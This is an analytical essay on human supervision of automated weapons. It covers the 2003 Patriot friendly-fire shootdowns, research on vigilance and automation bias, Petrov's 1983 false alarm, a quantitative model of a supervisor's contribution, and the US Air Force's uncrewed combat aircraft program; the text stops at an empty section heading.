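In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers supervising Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the computer had misidentified something harmless as an enemy missile, and soldiers at the controls could in principle have prevented the shot.

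### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

Patriot's radar detects and classifies objects in the air, and a crew in a van launches missiles at the hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode, the crew is "in the loop", which means nothing fires until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the crew is "on the loop", and the system fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

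John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, an occasional mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. But Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly, and its software handled unusual or ambiguous objects poorly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

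Crews began using Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in every step. The Army was delighted with Patriot, despite anecdotal reports that it had nearly hit friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

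### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the incident. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, while a Patriot crew watched for ballistic missiles. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

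As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. A symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the Patriot crew. The battery sent an electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault its aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that coalition aircraft used.

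The crew launched the missile themselves, in what they believed was self-defence. The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

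Nobody was disciplined for downing the Tornado. US Central Command found that the crew had followed its procedures and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted crews to check a target before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, so the switch for preparing launchers also became the way to consent to fire.

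On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's findings, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which agreed. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and thought the missile was heading towards it. With each report, the batteries and the command centre became more confident that they were tracking a missile.

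According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had created a false track on the radar. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because the same interference could have misled both.

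The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare to shoot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile near the predicted point and found White's jet, which the missile destroyed.

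In Hawley's account nobody consciously decided to fire, but in two other accounts somebody did, mistakenly. According to The Washington Post's report of Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, according to which an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

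An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the director had done what the Army trained him to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made them nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a crew can request permission, though luckily no more came.

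### Two of eleven

American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so 18% of their targets were on their own side. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, nonetheless judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage.

The panel's figures also help explain how an apparently reliable system could go wrong so often. In thirty days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. If the system had led its crews to fire at a friendly aircraft on only one flight in 20,000, it would still have caused about two mistaken shots, alongside nine correct ones. A soldier who knew only that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile would have trusted the next alarm too much. To judge the alarm well, the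 soldier also needed to know how many friendly aircraft were flying for each enemy missile.

Hawley blames naive trust and poor preparation. The Army assumed that the system was right and trained its crews in rote drills. He argues that the Army's leaders did not understand how much monitoring an automated system differs from operating one by hand. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official policy on human control.

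He also blames the design. In automatic mode, crews had few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places in the process where a person can influence what the system does next. An operator might want to tell the computer to keep tracking an object but hold fire until its path became clearer. That is harder when the only choices are to let the system run or stop it. The standby order was an attempt to add a leverage point, but it failed because the same action could mean two different things.

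### Why attention fails in monitoring

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists had studied the boredom for decades. Norman Mackworth published the classic experiment in 1948, after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators looking for submarines missed more of them late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Mackworth found that people did better if they worked in half-hour spells with rests between, or if he told them whether their responses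 were right.

The volunteers still caught most of the jumps at the end, so the experiment does not show that people are unable to monitor for long. But they saw a signal every few minutes, while a Patriot crew may wait weeks for one. A crew also cannot learn much from feedback when hardly anything happens.

Mackworth's result explains only part of what went wrong in 2003. His volunteers missed signals, but the Patriot crews noticed theirs at once and failed to doubt it. Doubting it would have taken what engineers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A soldier who had followed the returning aircraft for the previous hour would have had reason to wonder whether a descending object near an airfield was one of them, while one who had been waiting for the computer to raise an alarm would have had to work this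 out in the last minute. Hawley says that people who have handed over a task are slower to spot something abnormal and to take control again.

People supervising several machines can instead have too much to do. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each participant controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Those with 16 performed significantly worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance also fell when people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

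The two experiments suggest that a supervisor needs enough work to stay involved but not so much that there is no time to think. This is harder to achieve in air defence because the work arrives unevenly, and a crew that is the right size for a quiet night may be far too small for an attack. Even the Navy study measured how well people managed missiles, not whether they noticed when the software had picked a wrong target.

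### The Patriot Vigilance Project

Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how his branch had got into this position. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' reports, interviewing people and watching crews train. They called this the Patriot Vigilance Project, but soon concluded that the causes went far beyond operators' inattention.

The team traced the shootdowns to what it called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without checking whether the crew could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but nobody had fully fixed the problem or put it into operators' training. The branch's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews who had mastered the drills believed they were ready for combat.

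The team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it develop much greater expertise in its crews. The Defense Science Board agreed, and wanted training to include confusing scenarios with surprises.

*Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley and published in Armed Forces Journal, describes the Army's response. The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. This gave commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003 without using one switch for two purposes.

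The team worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate deliberate practice, a training method in which learners work through hard cases with expert guidance. The participants came from a serving Patriot unit, and the results were good. Units then gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method that the equipment was meant to support. The team thought crews needed several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army kept moving soldiers between posts, and few stayed that long.

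Equipment problems were easier to fix than training problems because someone was required to fix them. When a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the programme's managers had to submit a repair plan, and an independent evaluator checked their progress. According to Hawley, the same evaluator could tell the commands in charge of training about a problem but could not require them to respond. During a test of new Patriot software a few years after the war, crews again made errors like those of 2003.

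By 2017 the Army had also accepted that the system could be wrong, and it taught trainees how to question its classifications. But Hawley still found training too short, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred when tests departed from the script. The Army had taught crews to question the system without giving them enough practice to know when they should.

### The case against blaming the crews

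Ding argues that the main causes lay much earlier, in how the Pentagon bought software. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, followed the waterfall model, working through requirements, design, development and testing in a fixed order. Soldiers tried the product only near the end, when changing its basic design cost too much. The identification system's poor performance was already well known from training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

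Patriot had suffered from the same distance between users and programmers in 1991, when a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software lost precision if the computer ran too long without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long.

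Ding also doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003, because they would still have had little time and poor information. This is plausible for the F/A-18, where several stations appeared to confirm a missile, but less convincing for the Tornado. The British inquiry thought that a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown, and an expert crew might have known that an object that changed course to follow an approach route was probably not a missile.

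The two explanations are compatible. Hawley also criticises the way the Pentagon develops weapons, and Ding draws on his work. Better software would have produced fewer false alarms, and a better crew might have caught some of those that remained. Hawley and Ding disagree mainly about where reform would do the most good. Fixing the software, as Ding suggests, helps every crew at once, including the newest. But no developer will anticipate everything, so somebody still needs to be able to recognise the cases the software gets wrong.

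### Whether the crews lacked virtue, skill or a real chance to decide

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a real decision to make, though in poor conditions. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, but the inquiry does not suggest they were required to. They could have waited, but if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

Holding fire would have taken physical courage, as it does for a private at a checkpoint who gives a driver another second. This complicates the idea that supervising a machine leaves no room for the old martial virtues. But courage alone would not have given the crew a reason to wait. They believed the missile was real, and a brave crew who believed that could reasonably have fired to protect their comrades. They lacked information and the skill to question what they had, and there is no good evidence that they cared too little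 about whom they killed.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge because the accounts conflict. If Hawley is right, the tactical director never had a proper chance to decide, because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that, under the standby arrangement, his order would fire a missile. If instead an operator approved the shot without examining the information, he had a chance to decide and failed to use it. Even that would not prove bad character, since his training had taught him that a good operator trusted the system.

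*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an engineering thesis on the Tornado shootdown, starts from the principle that operators' errors are products of their environment. This usefully corrects investigations that stop once they have found someone to blame. Taken too far, it would also mean that no operator deserved credit for a good decision. Character still matters when two soldiers with the same training and the same screen would act differently, but neither shootdown allows that comparison.

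The crews' training was also a form of habituation, but the Army had them practise speed and trust when they needed to practise doubt as well. Some of their passivity came from these drills, so the case does not show that supervision by itself makes soldiers passive. A different army might have taught its crews to challenge the machine. The case also does not show that the crews lost good judgment they once had, because nobody measured their judgment before and after they began using the automatic mode.

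A third incident suggests that direct control does not reliably prevent friendly fire either. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, killing no one. The pilot decided for himself to use force, but like the Patriot crews, he acted on an electronic warning triggered by his own side.

Hawley thinks the best protection is an organisation that expects errors, such as the crew of an aircraft carrier's flight deck or a nuclear submarine. He calls their attitude "intelligent wariness" and says that both individuals and crews find it hard to sustain. It resembles the vigilance that a good supervisor needs, but it also depends on how leaders run the organisation. He also warns against checking too much, because in a mass missile attack, a crew that insisted on examining each target could let some missiles through.

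### Air-defence crews by 2026

The Army eventually restricted the automatic mode. According to Brookings, the Army's air-defence manual as of about 2020 had crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode but usually used the automatic one.

This rule restores the human decision for any aircraft that the computer recognises as an aircraft. It would not by itself have saved the Tornado, which the computer had classed as an anti-radiation missile, or the F/A-18, where the computer reported a ballistic missile. A crew can follow the rule and still depend on the computer's classification to know which rule applies.

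Crews using systems other than Patriot have also continued to mistake aircraft for missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The jet's two crew members ejected safely.

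Reformers are now trying to protect the time a supervisor has to decide. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and the law would exempt defensive systems that have to act quickly, probably including Patriot when it is defending against ballistic missiles. The five-second minimum would also have done little for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because by the British estimate they already had a minute and needed a reason to use it.

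Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that policy should define human judgment across the whole process of an attack instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. In the Tornado's case, that would include the people who wrote the broad missile criteria and those who sent the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived. They had months to think about their decisions, far longer than the crew's minute at most. But some errors will always reach the crew, and in 2017 Hawley still found that the Army reassigned soldiers before they had become good at catching such errors.

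## Overriding the machine: Petrov's decision and later experiments

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

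In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, because so few would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. The warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars, which worked separately from the satellites, showed nothing. He also said he had not been certain the alarm was false.

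His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm, and he received no reward. He thought a reward would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov showed moral courage, since a mistake could have left his country unprepared for an attack. But unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, he also had a second source of information and a good reason to find the alarm strange. An equally brave officer with only the satellite warning might have passed it on.

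Petrov attributed his decision partly to his civilian education, and said his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. If he was right, he already had this judgment when he started the job, as Hovd would expect. But his own explanation is weak evidence, and nobody knows what his colleagues would have done.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's bad advice, as the soldier at the fence would if she let the weapon fire on a man whose empty hands she could see. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine has given no warning, as the soldier would if she missed an attacker the software had not marked. The Modern War Institute at West Point calls the habit behind both "accept-and-forget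 thinking".

One cause is that checking takes effort. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe another cause, moral buffering, in which people may defer to a machine because they will feel less guilty if things go wrong. Someone who defers for this reason may have noticed the problem, so training her to look harder would not help.

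The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

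It can be hard to tell from outside whether automation bias caused a mistake. Keating describes a September 2026 CNN report about American preparations to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. An analyst using AI had wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. Keating thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. But he acknowledges that CNN did not explain how the analyst used the AI, so we do not know whether the analyst ignored contrary evidence or never had any.

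### Advice that people could not check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily civilians would defer to a robot. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. Finally, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

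The researchers had reminded participants that errors could kill children, and the robot's introduction warned that it could be wrong. In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants still changed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

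These people could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring made sense given that belief, but they had no good evidence for it. Those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed became eight or nine points less confident on a 100-point scale.

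Knowing a little about AI may make people more willing to defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds, then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI feel confident in it but don't know enough to recognise its limits. If they are right, a short course on a weapon's software could make a supervisor more likely to trust it too much. However, their measure includes people who changed a wrong answer to a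 right one, so it shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of adopting wrong advice, versus 18% for the public.

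The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. This looks like calibrated trust, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may help to explain it. They cannot show this, because they did not test the cadets before their education began. The cadets had also volunteered for the survey, and they took it in 2025, three years after the public did.

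The study's figures on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. But they count a person as following advice only if she changes her answer to match it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. They count 516, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Many of the supposed rejections may therefore have come from cadets who kept an answer that was already right.

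Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed Australian trainee officers filmed scenes of a stranger approaching with either a rifle or a camera. The trainees aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. In simple scenes, where trainees felt confident in what they saw, the labels had no significant effect on their choices.

This result counts against both the hope that labels will prevent mistakes and the fear that they will cause them. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre points out that optimists and pessimists about these tools both assume soldiers will pay attention to them.

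These experiments suggest that people defer less to advice when they can check it themselves. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on, while the Australian trainees could look at the rifle or camera. The two groups also differed in training and task, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, the soldier at the fence could reject a wrong label in clear daylight but might accept it at dusk, when the software may also be less reliable.

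Advice can also change people's moral views, even when they agree on the facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing only civilians would kill about 4 million people, and sacrificing only soldiers would kill about 6 million.

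After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. Because the advice to protect civilians always came second, the experiment cannot show whether these cadets were yielding to the latest recommendation or returning to what they really believed. The robot and the human adviser had almost equal influence, so the cadets were not especially susceptible to advice from a machine.

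In the largest study of military personnel, participants were more suspicious of the system's advice than deferential to it. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments that tested a realistic copy of a targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause a great deal of collateral damage. Explanations of the system's advice reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

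In a 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a researcher who has run a similar experiment argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting. These findings support that complaint, but they do not show that soldiers resist bad advice in war. Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and they do not have real targets waiting or a commander asking why they are slow.

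Nobody in these experiments risked a career or a comrade's life by disagreeing with the machine, so the results are better evidence of how people judge than of whether they have the courage to act on their judgment.

### Fifty-eight overrides

Suppose that software recommends 1,000 attacks on people approaching a base and is wrong about ten of them, an error rate of 1%. A supervisor reviews each recommendation. She catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations. That sounds like good work, and her record looks like this:

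| | Software was right (990 cases) | Software was wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| She rejects the attack | About 50 | 8 |
| She approves the attack | About 940 | 2 |

She overrides the software about 58 times and is right in only eight cases, or 14%. A commander who saw this record might tell her to trust the machine, and she might decide to do so herself. Her experience on duty could discourage her even more, because attackers she wrongly spared may reach the fence, but she may never learn that the eight people she rightly spared were harmless.

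The poor record comes mainly from how rarely the software errs. If it were wrong in 10% of cases, the same supervisor would catch 80 errors and reject 45 correct recommendations, so 64% of her overrides would be right, though she would be no more skilled or brave. As engineers improve a weapon, its supervisors may therefore look worse and lose confidence, even if their judgment has not changed.

Whether she does more good than harm depends on how serious each mistake is. Without her, the software would make ten errors, but with her there are about 52, because she misses two of those and adds 50. To reduce the total, she would have to reject fewer than about 0.8% of the correct recommendations.

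But the errors are not equally bad. Each of her eight successes saves an innocent person, and each of her 50 failures lets an attacker through. If killing an innocent person is more than about six times as bad as failing to stop an attacker, her work is still worthwhile. That could be true if a patrol can catch the attackers who get past the weapon, but not if each one carries a bomb.

Courage makes matters worse when a supervisor rejects more recommendations without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. Suppose a bolder supervisor rejects 20% of the correct recommendations and still catches eight errors. She saves nobody extra and lets about 198 attackers through. Her comrades would be safer with someone more timid, even though she may have acted bravely each time, knowing that her commander would be angry.

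The first supervisor's overrides are still useful as warnings. The software is wrong in about 1% of all the cases where it selects a person to attack, but in about 14% of the cases where she overrides it. If there is time, a colleague could review just those 58 cases. If he is as accurate as she is and his mistakes are independent of hers, he would uphold about six of her eight correct overrides and only two or three of her 50 wrong ones. The software and the two people together would make about six errors, fewer than the software alone.

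This works only if the colleague can form his own view. If he sees the same misleading information, he will tend to repeat her mistakes, much as two Patriot batteries may have confirmed the same false track.

### Measuring what a supervisor adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. For a weapon whose supervisor can accept or reject the machine's classification, their formula is:

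Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's classification of a figure as a target or not, and Z is the outcome, either an attack or no attack. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If each possible outcome x has probability p(x), then H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the machine's classification.

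If the supervisor always follows the machine, we can predict exactly what will happen from its classification, so her share is 0%. If her decisions have no connection with the machine's classifications, her share is 100%.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to an ideally rational supervisor who knows how good the machine is and has information that it lacks. Her share depends largely on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets. It falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive, even though she has the final say. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is about 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor.

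They conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. An army might keep supervisors mainly to satisfy a rule, then blame them for outcomes they hardly influenced. This strengthens Vallor's doubts about the veto, because a soldier who contributes very little to decisions also gets little practice making them.

The supervisor's values can also affect her share. If she thinks killing an innocent person is much worse than the weapon's designers did, she will want stronger evidence before attacking and will sometimes reject a recommendation they would accept. Douer and Meyer find that a large difference of this kind can raise her share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even when the machine is three times as sensitive. A soldier's character could affect the calculation here, though a cruel supervisor's values could raise her share as well.

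A high share does not mean good judgment. Suppose the machine classifies half of 1,000 figures as targets and half as harmless, and a supervisor reverses 58 of its classifications, eight correctly and 50 wrongly, with the reversals split evenly between the two groups. Her share is about 32%. If she made only the eight correct reversals, her share would fall to about 7%. A supervisor who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

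The model also averages over many decisions, weighting them equally. Under the same assumptions, someone who overrides a machine once in 10,000 cases has a share of about 0.15%. If that one case is a false warning of nuclear attack, it may matter more than the other 9,999 together. Douer and Meyer present the measure as an aid to design, and it is useful for identifying supervisors who change almost nothing, but it cannot measure whether the few changes they make are worthwhile.

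Their model leaves out time, so it can give the same score to someone who approves attacks and someone who monitors them, even if the monitor has too few seconds to use what she knows.

### What moral courage needs

Supervisors need a reason to disagree with the machine before they can show moral courage in a lethal decision, and they have none if they see only its conclusion. Petrov had the ground radars, and the soldier at the fence has the video. An army could give her more evidence by letting her speak to a guard nearby. Disagreeing is harder when the system hides the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which a system presents a single best target and filters out competing possibilities before the commander sees them, so even a brave commander cannot choose one of them.

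She also needs time to form a view before the machine's answer influences it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate first, or giving them advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but it tested advice about healthy meals, so the approach still needs testing with weapons. It would suit someone who approves attacks better than someone who monitors them.

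Protection from punishment matters because people tend to judge harmful action more harshly than equally harmful inaction, as research cited by Kahn and colleagues shows. They may therefore blame a monitor more for stopping a weapon and letting an attacker through than for letting the weapon kill the wrong man. If an army punished every wrong rejection, the supervisor in the example of the 58 overrides would soon learn to approve everything. The army would punish her about 50 times, but might never blame her for the two innocent people she failed to save, because the software had made the same mistake.

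Armies should therefore protect a supervisor who had good reason to object but turned out to be wrong, though they need not protect one who rejected recommendations without looking. They should also question careless approvals, or supervisors will still find it safer to agree. According to War on the Rocks, the command climate and the criteria for evaluating people help determine whether an institution treats judgment as an obligation or as friction. If a commander ranks supervisors by how many recommendations they clear in an hour, they will have little reason to rely on a promise not to punish dissent.

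Soldiers in a well-run unit would need less moral courage to make routine objections. This is a good reason to improve the unit, although its soldiers might then get less practice in defying pressure. Some risk would also remain, because a soldier who stops the weapon may let in someone who kills her friends, and no regulation can protect her from living with that. Armies could learn more about moral courage by running exercises in which a superior presses a supervisor to accept a recommendation that she can see is wrong.

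## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fight alongside its crewed fighters. A fighter pilot flying nearby will often give them their tasks. Unlike the soldier at the fence, this pilot has his own aircraft to fly and may be in danger. He has also spent years doing the work he now hands to software. The first people to direct these jets will therefore have the experience Vallor thinks a supervisor needs, but their successors may not.

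### Two kinds of software and a tablet

Each uncrewed jet has two kinds of software, as three Air Force officers explained at a February panel transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely. Mission autonomy carries out tactics, which a pilot would otherwise do. The Air Force buys them separately so that it can replace the mission software without changing the flight software.

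The pilot sends orders from a tablet over a data link, and the mission software reports back to show whether it is following them. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) describes a test in which an F-22 pilot directed an older drone that stood in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The pilot could change the drone's route, send it on patrol or order it to engage an airborne threat. Defense One (2025) reported on an earlier F-22 demonstration by General Atomics, which a company spokesperson believed was the first of its kind.

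A pilot need not direct the same uncrewed jet for a whole mission. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use these aircraft, told the panel that dozens of people might deal with one jet in a day. A pilot could therefore order an attack without knowing what limits the last person had set, and land without learning how the attack ended.

### The tests of 2026 and the production decision

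In April, Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit flew one of the two competing designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Operators used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start takeoff and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Jensen said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" had controlled every sortie.

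The unit held a second exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from 20 to 24 July, according to The War Zone's *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (2026). UK Defence Journal's *New American combat drones armed and flown in desert* reports that this time the unit also flew General Atomics' rival design, the YFQ-42A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* adds that the jets worked with crewed aircraft while the service's operational testers observed. The official accounts of both exercises cover sorties, tactics and logistics, but mention no difficult decision about whether to attack.

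Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters, told the February panel to expect a production decision by the end of the year. The decision came on 17 June, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. General Atomics and Anduril both won contracts, four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force wants more than 150 jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its article *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Six companies may supply mission software, and the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It has ordered the aircraft before choosing the software that its pilots will have to learn to judge.

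Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November, software from the company Shield AI flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) says that both designs have now fired a missile at a digital target and will join the Emerald Flag exercise in December.

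### Who decides to fire

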